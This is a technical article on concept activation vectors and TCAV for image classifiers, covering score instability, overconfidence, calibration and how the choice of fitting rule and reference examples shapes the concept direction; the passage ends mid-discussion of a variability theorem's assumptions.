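# Concept activation vectors and linear concept probes: instability, overconfidence and calibration

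## What a concept activation vector is and how TCAV uses it

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that represents a concept people recognise, such as "striped" or "red". To find it, researchers run examples of the concept through the network and fit a linear classifier to the resulting activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018) introduced CAVs and a method that uses them, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV scores, from 0 to 1, how consistently a concept pushes a network towards one of its classes, for instance whether stripes push an image classifier towards "zebra". Analysts can choose the concept after the network has been trained, without retraining it.

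TCAV has since become a standard tool for explaining networks in human terms, in medical imaging and other fields. Its scores depend on which examples the analyst draws. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the same analysis may give 0.7 in one run and 0.5, the neutral value, in another.

### Activations and directions

An image classifier is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the results on. The list a layer produces for an input is called that input's activation at that layer. In the convolutional networks common in vision, a layer's output is a grid of values, which the analyst flattens into one long list. For example, a grid of 14 × 14 positions with 512 channels each becomes a list of 100,352 numbers, so each image is a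 point in a space with 100,352 dimensions. At the end of the chain, the network produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

Stripes need not correspond to any single number in the list. The next layer takes weighted sums of the numbers, and a weighted sum measures how far a point lies along some direction. If later layers are to respond to stripes in one step, striped and unstriped images should therefore differ along a direction. This makes it plausible that a network represents a concept as a direction, but doesn't prove it, since a network could also store a concept in a curved region of the space. Wenkmann and Garreau describe extensions of TCAV that fit such regions. Kim and colleagues relied on earlier experiments in which simple linear classifiers had found meaningful directions in trained networks. *Understanding AI from the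 Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) of research on the internal workings of networks, still lists the "linear representation hypothesis" among the field's core hypotheses.

### The procedure, with zebras and stripes

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. The analyst first gathers concept examples, which are pictures of striped things, with or without zebras among them, and reference examples, which are usually random pictures. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the widely used software library Captum, uses 120 striped images and several sets of 120 random ones, and keeps the random images distinct from both the striped images and the zebras. Many analyses use fewer examples. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, concepts in Broden, a popular collection of labelled concept images, have about 50 examples on average. In one of their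 tests, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.

The analyst runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer $l$ and records the activations. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart. It has a list of weights $w$ and an intercept $b$, chosen so that $w \cdot a + b$ comes out positive for the activations $a$ of striped images and negative for the others, as far as possible. The boundary between the two sides is the flat surface where $w \cdot a + b = 0$. The weight vector stands at right angles to that surface and points to the striped side. Scaled to length one, it is the CAV:

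$$v_C^l = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The whole classifier is a linear concept probe and can label new images as striped or not, but TCAV uses only the classifier's direction.

Now the zebras come in. For each zebra image $x$ the analyst computes the gradient of the zebra logit at layer $l$, which is a list of how fast the logit rises as each number in the activation increases. The dot product of this gradient with the CAV is the sensitivity score:

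$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the activation of image $x$, and $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, from layer $l$ to the logit of class $k$. A positive score means that an infinitesimal push of the activation in the "striped" direction would raise the zebra logit. The image itself stays the same.

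The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity score, where $X_k$ denotes the set of images of class $k$:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ in } X_k \text{ with } S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0}{\text{number of all images in } X_k}$$

A made-up layer with only two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let the CAV be (0.8, 0.6), and take five zebra images.

| Zebra image | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity score | Positive? |
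|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.10 | yes |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28 | yes |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 | yes |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0.1) | −0.40 + 0.06 = −0.34 | no |
| 5 | (0.3, −0.35) | 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03 | yes |

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to interpret the score. A score near 1 means that the concept mostly favours the class, a score near 0 means that it mostly counts against the class, and a score of 0.5 means that it has no consistent influence.

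Image 1 and image 5 count equally here, although image 1's sensitivity score is more than thirty times image 5's. Turning the CAV by about four and a half degrees, to (0.75, 0.66), changes image 5's score to −0.006 and lowers the TCAV score from 0.8 to 0.6. Kim and colleagues noted that one could use a measure that takes the size of the scores into account. But Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that a large sensitivity score only shows that the gradient lines up with the CAV. Moving along the concept might raise the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

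### Testing the score against chance

Any two sets of images will produce a CAV, even two random sets, and the score of such a meaningless vector can be far from 0.5. A score of 1 from one run is therefore poor evidence by itself. The clearest case is a layer with no non-linear function after it. The logit is then a weighted sum of the activation, so its gradient is the same for every image, and so is the sensitivity score. The sensitivity is therefore positive for all the images or for none of them. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) leaves such layers out of its analyses because every CAV there scores exactly 0 or exactly 1.

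Kim and colleagues proposed repeating the fitting many times, typically 500, with a new batch of reference examples each time. A concept with a real influence should give similar scores across runs. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the scatter between runs would explain. Because they test more than one hypothesis, they tighten the threshold with a Bonferroni correction. They discard any CAV that fails the test.

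The published code uses a slightly different test. Schrouff and colleagues found, after consulting the original authors, that it compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, fitted to random images on both sides, instead of with a fixed 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues follow this version with 30 CAVs per concept and a significance threshold of 0.01. The average score over their random CAVs is often very close to 0.5, as expected, because swapping the two random sets of images reverses the vector, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1. The number of runs varies a good deal in practice, and the short usage example in the *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* code repository sets the number of random experiments to two.

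With many runs, a concept can pass the test even if its influence is very small. If 500 scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045 and the t-statistic is about 4.5. That result is highly significant, but hardly anyone would care about an influence of that size. The concept examples also stay the same in every run, so the test cannot detect a poor choice of striped pictures.

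### What Kim and colleagues tested

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs match their labels. They ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. They then applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, using concepts that were not among the networks' classes. Many of these tests used a "relative" CAV, which contrasts one concept with related ones (striped against dotted and meshed) instead of with random images. TCAV found that red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and the Siberian husky for dogsleds. It also found that the "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", and that "arms" was more important for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tried. The "dotted" concept scored high for zebras in one GoogLeNet layer, but the significance test removed it.

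These results are encouraging, but they were judged mostly against what people already believed about the networks. A caption experiment compared TCAV with something closer to a known answer. The team wrote a word into each picture in a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong words. They then tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have used the image. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and the TCAV score for the image concept was also high. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept were higher in networks trained with less reliable captions.

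Fifty people recruited online answered the same question using saliency maps, the older kind of explanation that highlights influential pixels. They picked the more important concept 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. TCAV therefore did better than its main alternative on this task, but the evidence comes from only four networks and three classes, and the ground truth is itself an approximation.

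The last application was to a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that belongs to grade 2, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. This disagreement with medical knowledge was useful because it pointed to an error that the consulted doctor wanted to correct.

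### Readable and used

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish two uses of a CAV. The accuracy of the linear concept probe on held-out images indicates whether the network encodes the concept. The sensitivity scores are meant to show whether the network uses the concept for its prediction.

Take the two-number layer again, and let the first number track stripes and the second track colour. Suppose the zebra logit is three times the first number. A probe for colour can be perfectly accurate, with a CAV of (0, 1), yet the gradient is (3, 0) for every image and the sensitivity to colour is exactly zero. The concept is readable and unused. (The TCAV score would be 0, as if colour counted against zebras, because the standard definition treats zero and negative sensitivities alike. Should the fitted CAV tilt slightly, to (0.1, 0.995), every sensitivity becomes 0.3 and the score jumps to 1.)

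Real networks do store information that doesn't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with this task. Yet small non-linear probes recovered the tense of new sentences from the models' activations with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for guessing. Probes did about equally well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In a further comparison on the full training data, starting with random vectors instead lowered probe accuracy to between 60 and 63 per cent.

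Accuracy must also be compared with a baseline before it can count as evidence of encoding. With 50 concept examples and 1,000 reference examples, a probe that always outputs "not striped" is right 95 per cent of the time. A common control is to refit the probe on shuffled labels and measure its accuracy again. *Excess Separability* (2026), in a summary of this literature, notes that a failed probe is also weak evidence that the network does not encode the property, because it shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that point in the network.

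### Calibration, and two meanings of "overconfident"

Linear concept probes can output the probability that a concept is present. A probe is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the concept is present. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.8 to "striped" for each of ten images. The probe is calibrated on this set if eight of the images are striped, and overconfident if only six are.

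The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, puts a number on such errors. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the image is striped and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If six of ten images are striped, a probe that always outputs 0.8 scores (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. This overconfident probe does worse than one that has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5, which scores 0.25. A probe that always outputs 0.6 is calibrated and scores 0.24, but it is nearly useless because it can't tell striped images from the rest. A probe that outputs 1 for the striped images and 0 for the rest gets a perfect score of 0. The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and how well the probe tells the images apart.

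A TCAV score is harder to judge in this way because it is a share of images, not the probability of a particular claim. Schnoor and colleagues supply the claim that an input's underlying sensitivity, without the sampling noise in the CAV, is positive. Image 5 in the table had a sensitivity score of 0.03. If new examples would typically shift that score by 0.1, the probability that the underlying value is positive is only about 62 per cent (assuming normally distributed noise and no prior leaning either way). TCAV still records a full vote for the image, which is what they mean when they call the hard 0-or-1 vote "overconfident".

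Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, similarly consider it irrational for a probe to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 on little evidence. They add that a probability near the middle of the range can reflect either a fuzzy concept or a lack of evidence. For example, only about 60 per cent of people call an olive a fruit, and someone who has seen a single example of an unfamiliar concept may also be 60 per cent sure about the next case.

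In all these cases the score is overconfident, meaning that it is nearer 0 or 1 than the evidence supports. Writers on TCAV also use "overconfident" loosely for a different fault, overstated importance, where the score makes a concept seem to matter more than it does when someone changes it and holds everything else fixed. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) found high scores for concepts that a network ignores, and reports that TCAV tends to "overestimate" importance.

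Either fault can occur without the other. With a hundred thousand reference examples, a CAV might be estimated so precisely that the sign of nearly every sensitivity score is beyond doubt, even though editing the concept out of the pictures does not change the network's output. A score of 1 is then well supported as a statement about the vector but wrong as a statement about the concept. Ten examples of a concept that the network does use can also produce a score of 1, which is correct but overconfident. Collecting more examples would help only in the second case.

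## How the examples and the classifier fix the direction

Many different probe directions can separate the same examples perfectly. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the activation after the stage called "layer2" is a grid of 28 × 28 positions with 512 channels, or 401,408 numbers. A typical analysis has about 50 concept images and as many reference images, and 100 points span at most 100 of those dimensions. An analyst could add to the probe's weights any vector at right angles to all 100 points without changing the probe's output on any example. There are more than 401,000 independent vectors of this kind. Unless one of the points happens to lie in the flat subspace through the others, a flat boundary also exists for every possible labelling of them, which is why even two random sets of images produce a CAV.

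The choice between these boundaries matters for the zebra images because their gradients are not confined to the 100 dimensions. It can matter even with four points in two dimensions. If the concept points are (2, 0) and (4, 4) and the reference points are (0, 0) and (−2, 4), every direction between (1, −1) and (1, 1), a range of 90 degrees, has a boundary that separates the two pairs. For an image whose gradient is (1, 3), the sensitivity score is negative over about 27 of those degrees and positive over the rest, so its sign depends on which direction the fitting rule selects.

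### The fitting rules

Each example $i$ has an activation $a_i$ and a label $t_i$, which is +1 for a concept example and −1 for a reference example. The rules below all compute the weight vector $w$ as a weighted sum of the activations, but they differ in how much weight each example gets.

Most TCAV analyses use a linear support vector machine (SVM). It looks for the boundary with the widest empty strip, or margin, on either side, and charges a penalty for examples that fall inside the strip or on the wrong side:

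$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - t_i(w\cdot a_i + b)\bigr), \qquad w = \sum_i \alpha_i\, t_i\, a_i, \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le C$$

The constant $C$ sets how heavily a violation is penalized. In the second formula, which describes the solution, the multiplier $\alpha_i$ is zero for every example that lies beyond the margin on its own side, so only examples on the margin or violating it contribute to the solution. These are the support points, and deleting any other example leaves the solution unchanged.

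Penalised logistic regression estimates the probability that the concept is present. It minimises the first expression below, and setting the gradient to zero gives the second:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \log\bigl(1 + e^{-t_i(w\cdot a_i + b)}\bigr) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad w = \frac1\lambda \sum_i (1 - p_i)\, t_i\, a_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the fitted probe assigns to the correct label of example $i$. Every example contributes, but one with $p_i$ at 99 per cent has a fiftieth of the weight of one at 50 per cent. With a weak penalty and separable examples, the weight concentrates on the examples with the lowest $p_i$, and the direction approaches that of the SVM. A strong penalty keeps all the probabilities near 50 per cent, so the examples count almost equally.

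Exactly equal weights within each group give the difference of means:

$$w = \bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{reference}}$$

Martin (2019) proposed this rule for CAVs in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a master's dissertation at Cambridge. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) derived the same vector differently in *Navigating Neural Space* and named it PatternCAV. While a classifier predicts the label from the activations, PatternCAV predicts each coordinate of the activation from the label. With two groups, the best slope for a coordinate is the difference between the two group averages.

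FastCAV, which Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, introduced to save computing time, runs from the average of all the examples to the average of the concept examples. With $n_c$ concept and $n_r$ reference examples, a line of algebra gives

$$w = \bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{all}} = \frac{n_r}{n_c + n_r}\bigl(\bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{reference}}\bigr)$$

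Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept Activation Vectors* that FastCAV is exactly half of PatternCAV when the two groups are the same size. TCAV scales every CAV to length one, which removes this factor, so the difference of means, PatternCAV and FastCAV all give the same direction.

### Moving one point

The four points above show how changing an example affects each rule's result. The table gives the sensitivity score for each direction, scaled to length one, on an image with gradient (1, 3).

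| Examples | Maximum-margin direction | Sensitivity | Difference of means | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four points | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| Reference point (0, 0) replaced by (0, 2) | (2, −1) | −0.45 | (4, −1) | 0.24 |
| Concept point (4, 4) moved to (4, 2) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | (4, −1) | 0.24 |

In the original set, the widest strip runs from 0 to 2 on the horizontal axis, with (0, 0) and (2, 0) as its support points. The other two points lie two units beyond its edges and don't affect it. The concept points average (3, 2) and the reference points average (−1, 2), so the difference of means is (4, 0), and both rules give the same horizontal direction.

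Replacing (0, 0) by (0, 2) removes a support point. The closest approach between the two groups now runs from (0, 2) to (2.4, 0.8), a spot on the line between the two concept points. The point (4, 4), which had no influence before, becomes a support point with a small weight:

$$w = \tfrac{2}{9}(2,0) + \tfrac{1}{18}(4,4) - \tfrac{5}{18}(0,2) = \bigl(\tfrac23,\ -\tfrac13\bigr)$$

The maximum-margin direction turns by 27 degrees, and the sensitivity changes sign. The difference of means turns by only 14 degrees, because the average of the point's group moves half as far as the point does. With this direction, the sensitivity keeps its sign.

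In the last row, the SVM is the more stable of the two. The point (4, 4) is not a support point in the original set, and it stays beyond the margin when moved to (4, 2), so the maximum-margin direction does not change. The difference of means turns by the same 14 degrees as before. That is too little to change the sign of the score for an image with gradient (1, 3), but with a gradient of (1, 5) the score would go from positive to negative. A single borderline example can therefore change the SVM's direction substantially, while the difference of means is sensitive to a single extreme example.

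### Support points in real networks

An SVM depends on only a handful of examples in two dimensions, but on most of them in activation space. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted SVMs for 40 concepts to activations from near the end of seven networks, using 50 concept images and 50 random images for each concept. In ResNet-50, 77 per cent of the concept images and 98 per cent of the random ones were support vectors. The lowest figures were 52 per cent of concept images, in ConvNeXt-XXL, and 79 per cent of random images, in a small vision transformer. With so many dimensions, there is nearly always some direction in which an example sticks out towards the other group. Random images stick out more often, perhaps because images that share a concept sit closer together.

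Martin found a similar pattern in Inception v3, where 20 of the 34 striped training images were support points and removing any of the other 14 left the CAV unchanged. So the SVM is closer to the difference of means in practice than the toy example suggests, because both use most of the examples. The SVM still weights them unequally.

Fitting the classifier adds more variation. The original TCAV software approximates the SVM by stochastic gradient descent, which goes through the examples in random order and stops after a set number of passes or when progress slows. Martin noticed that the same examples gave surprisingly different directions under different random seeds. To measure the effect on TCAV scores, he combined ten sets of 50 reference images with ten random choices of training examples, which gave 100 scores for stripes and zebras per method. The table shows their means and standard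 deviations at two layers of Inception v3, of which "mixed9" is the deeper.

| Layer | One SVM | Average of 100 SVMs on the same examples | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed6 | 0.83 ± 0.054 | 0.85 ± 0.021 | 0.87 ± 0.012 |
| mixed9 | 0.48 ± 0.284 | 0.45 ± 0.166 | 0.56 ± 0.085 |

Averaging 100 SVMs trained on identical examples removes only the optimiser's randomness, and it cut the variance by about two thirds at mixed9 and by 85 per cent at mixed6. Much of the variance that seemed to come from the examples therefore came from unfinished optimisation, which a deterministic solver avoids without more data. The difference of means has no optimiser, and it halved the remaining standard deviation at mixed9. These results cover one concept and one class, although Martin reports that results for a wider set of concept-class pairs generally agreed.

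Martin also deleted 30 of the 34 striped images at random. The TCAV scores for zebras at the layer mixed8 stayed in a fairly narrow band, with both logistic regression and the difference of means. The directions changed more, and their cosine similarity to the original (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) fell as low as 0.75 for stripes and to about 0.6 for "grassland" with the class "lion". He suspects that scenes vary more than textures, and the grassland activations did lie further from their average than the striped ones.

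Adding random images to the striped set did surprisingly little harm to the difference of means. Simple algebra explains why. If a share $q$ of the concept images are really random ones, the concept average moves towards the reference average, and the difference becomes on average

$$(1-q)\,\bigl(\bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{reference}}\bigr)$$

The vector gets shorter but keeps its direction, and TCAV ignores its length. The sampling noise does grow relative to the vector, and adding 50 random images to the 34 striped ones moved the scores towards the 0.51 that random CAVs gave. An SVM does not preserve the direction in this way, because mislabelled images tend to fall on the wrong side of the boundary, where they become support vectors with the largest weight allowed.

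### Speed and agreement

The difference of means needs one pass through the examples. At the layer of ResNet-50 just before the classification step, Schmalwasser and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds per CAV with FastCAV and 13.8 seconds with an SVM. Across their eight networks, FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average and 63.6 times faster at best. The speedup matters when an analysis covers hundreds of concepts, many layers and dozens of reference sets. For one network with over a million activation coordinates at some layers, running the SVM on all layers would have taken more than four days, and the team abandoned the runs.

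The average accuracies of the two kinds of probe were usually within two percentage points of each other. In 2.8 per cent of individual cases, however, the accuracies were more than 25 points apart, more often in FastCAV's favour than in the SVM's. In one of these cases, from a vision transformer, the SVM reached 95 per cent and FastCAV 55 per cent.

The FastCAV and SVM directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this high, and two random directions in such a space would have a similarity close to zero. But these values correspond to angles of 36 and 26 degrees, and in the four-point example 27 degrees was enough to flip a sign. The effect on TCAV depends on how many images are close enough to the border to flip, and the evidence on this is mostly reassuring. In GoogLeNet, the two methods led to the same conclusions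 about ladybirds, fire engines, police vans and zebras. When an automatic procedure found the concepts, the scores of the four top-ranked ones for "police van" ran from 0.80 to 0.88 with FastCAV and from 0.70 to 0.78 with SVMs. The scores are of the same order of magnitude, but a reader who compares a FastCAV score from one study with an SVM score from another could mistake a gap of 0.1 for a finding.

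FastCAV also looks far more stable than the SVM, partly because of how the test was designed. Across 30 sets of random images, its vectors had an average similarity of 0.60 to 0.83 with one another, against 0.22 to 0.45 for the SVM. The concept images stayed the same in all 30 runs, so one of the two means behind each FastCAV vector never changed. Even if the concept images were random pictures, two FastCAV vectors would have a similarity of about 0.5. The figures therefore barely reflect the error that comes from the choice of concept images, since all 30 vectors share it.

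### The concept's direction and the best separator

A stable direction can still be the wrong one. Pahde and colleagues argue that a classifier's weights don't give the direction TCAV needs. TCAV is meant to measure how the model's output changes when the activation moves as it would if the concept appeared. A classifier is trained to find the direction that best separates the groups of examples, so it also uses coordinates unrelated to the concept.

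Suppose the first of two numbers rises by 1 when stripes appear, and also rises with brightness. The second number tracks brightness alone. Adding stripes moves the activation along (1, 0). The best stripe detector, however, subtracts some of the second number from the first, to cancel the part of the signal that brightness explains. Pahde and colleagues derive the amount. If brightness varies with variance 1 along the direction $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$, and each number has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the weights that leave the least noise are proportional to

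$$\Bigl(1,\ -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}\Bigr)$$

For $\tau$ = 45° and $\sigma^2$ = 0.1, the weights point along (1, −0.83), about 40 degrees away from the true direction. If a network's class score has the gradient (1, 3), adding stripes raises the score, but the sensitivity along the classifier's weights is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 before scaling. The explanation therefore has the wrong sign even though the probe is excellent. More examples do not help, because the weights converge to this tilted direction.

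Differences in scale are a second reason the classifier's weights can diverge from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. If one coordinate is measured in units ten times smaller, its values and the concept's effect on it become ten times larger. An unpenalised logistic regression compensates by making that coordinate's weight ten times smaller. If the concept's effect and the weights both pointed along (1, 1) before the change, the effect now points along (10, 1) and the weights along (0.1, 1), which are 79 degrees apart. The difference of means scales with the activations, so it changes in the same way as the concept's effect. Rescaling the coordinates before fitting reduces the problem for classifiers, but according to Pahde and colleagues, CAV analyses commonly skip this step.

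To test this on real networks, the researchers needed the true direction, which they found by taking pairs of images that were identical except for the concept and subtracting one activation from the other. The concepts were timestamps printed on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and body parts of computer-drawn birds. For all three concepts, and at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were. As expected, the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

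The birds also allowed a test of TCAV scores. Each of the ten species had exactly one fixed part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and all its other parts varied at random, so a network could only recognise the species by that part. The score for the defining part should then lie as far from 0.5 as possible. With the difference of means it did so for every species in VGG16 and in EfficientNet-B0. The classifier-based CAVs fell short in both networks, although most of them exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on new images. A probe's accuracy therefore cannot certify its direction. In ResNet-18 all the methods reached the extreme. (The measure was the distance from 0.5, so a score of 0 would have passed as well as a score of 1.)

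CAVs can also be used to repair a network, and a bad direction makes the repair less effective. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on skin photographs in which some melanoma pictures, and no others, had timestamps, so the networks learned the timestamp as a shortcut. They then retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the timestamp CAV. On test images that all had timestamps, VGG16's accuracy was 28 per cent before the repair, 30 to 37 per cent after repairs with CAVs from four kinds of classifier, and 69 per cent after repair with the difference of means. Accuracy on clean images fell from 82 to 80 per cent. The difference of means had a much smaller advantage in newer networks. In ResNet-50 it raised accuracy from 51 to 71 per cent, while logistic regression raised it to 69. In a vision transformer, accuracy rose from 67 per cent to 73 with the difference of means and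 72 with logistic regression. For real sticking plasters in the photographs, the difference of means beat the best classifier by one point in VGG16 and had no advantage in the other three networks.

The case for the difference of means assumes that everything besides the concept is noise unrelated to the label. These experiments satisfy that assumption better than most analyses do. If a concept occurs independently of the rest of the picture, the difference between the group averages estimates the average change that the concept causes, which is also how the experiments define the true direction. But the pictures an analyst collects for "striped" may be mostly close-ups of fabric, while the reference images are mostly scenes with sky and ground. The difference of means then includes every systematic difference between the two sets, including the close-up framing and the missing sky. A classifier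 might give such features less weight if they vary a lot within the groups, but this isn't guaranteed. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work. They also recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present, since that task requires separating the two groups.

### One family of rules

The rules turn out to be neighbours. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method from statistics, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ within the groups:

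$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\bigl(\bar a_{\text{concept}} - \bar a_{\text{reference}}\bigr)$$

In the example above, the inverse matrix subtracts the brightness. If the noise is the same in all directions, the matrix has no effect on the direction and the discriminant equals the difference of means. Schmalwasser and colleagues use this to argue that FastCAV and an SVM should agree when both groups are normally distributed with equal noise in all directions and nearly all examples are support points. They concede that these assumptions are strong. But the full discriminant did worse than FastCAV in seven of their eight networks, with 72 per cent accuracy against 89 in ResNet-50, because about a hundred images are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with billions of entries.

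Schnoor and colleagues give a common account of these methods. They treat the CAV as a random vector, because the examples that produce it are a random draw. For the difference of means, with group averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ in the underlying populations, they obtain

$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \mu_{\text{concept}} - \mu_{\text{reference}}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(w) = \frac{\Sigma_{\text{concept}}}{n_c} + \frac{\Sigma_{\text{reference}}}{n_r}$$

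so the variance shrinks in proportion to one over the number of examples. From the averages and covariances they can also predict how accurately a CAV will classify new inputs, if its outputs are normally distributed within each group. The predictions matched the measured results closely on synthetic data, on a small network for time series, and on ResNet-18 for the concept "blue" against pure noise.

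Their account also covers ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the weights. As $\lambda$ grows, the ridge direction approaches the difference of means, so $\lambda$ sets where the direction falls between the two answers of the previous section. In the brightness example, the ridge direction is (1, −0.83) without a penalty, (1, −0.31) at $\lambda$ = 1 and (1, −0.05) at $\lambda$ = 10. For the gradient (1, 3), the corresponding sensitivities before scaling are −1.5, 0.06 and 0.86. An analyst who tunes $\lambda$ for the best accuracy on held-out images therefore also unintentionally chooses the direction, and possibly the sign of the sensitivity.

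The theory for ridge regression assumes more examples than coordinates, whereas TCAV usually has fewer. The formulas for the difference of means hold for any number of examples and coordinates. The shared account describes how each rule responds to the examples, but it doesn't determine which direction is right, and it assumes that the examples represent the concept.

### Dropping the straight line

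All these rules assume that a concept lies in one direction. In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), Crabbé and van der Schaar objected that nothing in a network's training requires this. A classifier that ends in a weighted sum needs its classes to be linearly separable at the last hidden layer, but it isn't trained on concept labels. Their example has two striped classes, tigers and zebras, and two plain ones, lions and cows. If the tigers are at (1, 1), the zebras at (−1, −1), the lions at (1, −1) and the cows at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but not the striped classes from the plain ones. Both groups average (0, 0), so any direction the difference of means returns is sampling noise. With 100 images in 401,408 dimensions, a boundary will still separate the training examples, so the failure would only show up as poor accuracy on new ones.

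A concept activation region replaces the direction with a part of the space where concept examples are denser than the others. A kernel $\kappa$ measures how close two activations are, and the concept density at a point $h$ is

$$\rho(h) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(h, a_i^{\text{concept}}) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(h, a_i^{\text{reference}})$$

A positive value means that $h$ lies in the concept's region, which may consist of several separate clusters. Computing this value for a new image takes one comparison per example, so the computation grows with the size of the sets. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore draw the boundary with a kernel support vector classifier, a curved version of the SVM that compares new images only with its support vectors. They tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds, and report that regions describe the concepts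 substantially more accurately than linear boundaries do.

A region has no single direction to take a dot product with the gradient, so the sensitivity score can't be computed. Crabbé and van der Schaar replace it with the TCAR score, the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. They found that it agrees better than the TCAV score with human judgements of which concepts go with which classes. But the TCAR score depends only on the network up to the chosen layer, so it would stay the same if all the later layers were replaced with ones unaffected by stripes. It can show that a concept is readable at that layer, but not that the network uses it. Agreement with human judgements doesn't fill this gap, because people annotate what is in the images, which naturally matches what is readable at the layer.

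## How much the result changes with the random reference examples

Two analysts who study the same network with the same striped pictures will still get different CAVs, because they draw different reference images. Wenkmann and Garreau worked out how large this difference is and found that it shrinks at a predictable rate as the number of references grows. They also argue that the TCAV score may stay unstable however many references the analyst adds, though this requires inputs of a rather special kind.

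### The setting and its assumptions

The analysis keeps $n$ concept examples fixed and lets the number $N$ of reference examples grow without limit. This is close to ordinary practice, since labelled pictures of a concept are scarce, while ImageNet, the usual source of random images, has about a million. The probe is the penalised logistic regression of the previous section. The theory assumes that the references are independent draws from one distribution and that the software finds the probe's exact optimum. Wenkmann and Garreau extend Art Owen's analysis of logistic regression without a penalty when one class grows and the other stays fixed.

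Wenkmann and Garreau make four assumptions. First, references must surround the average concept activation, so that some fixed share of them lies beyond it in every direction. Without a penalty, this assumption is needed to keep the weights from growing forever. The penalty already prevents this, as they note in one version of the proof, so the assumption matters less here than it did for Owen. Second, the intercept $b$ must fall so that $Ne^{b}$ approaches a constant, which is natural because the proportion of concept examples falls like $1/N$. Third, very large reference activations must be extremely rare. This is a safe assumption for images because pixel values have a limited range, so the activations are bounded. Fourth, the weight vector $w_N$ must converge to some fixed vector $w_\infty$. The theorem therefore assumes that the CAV settles and derives only how fast it does so.

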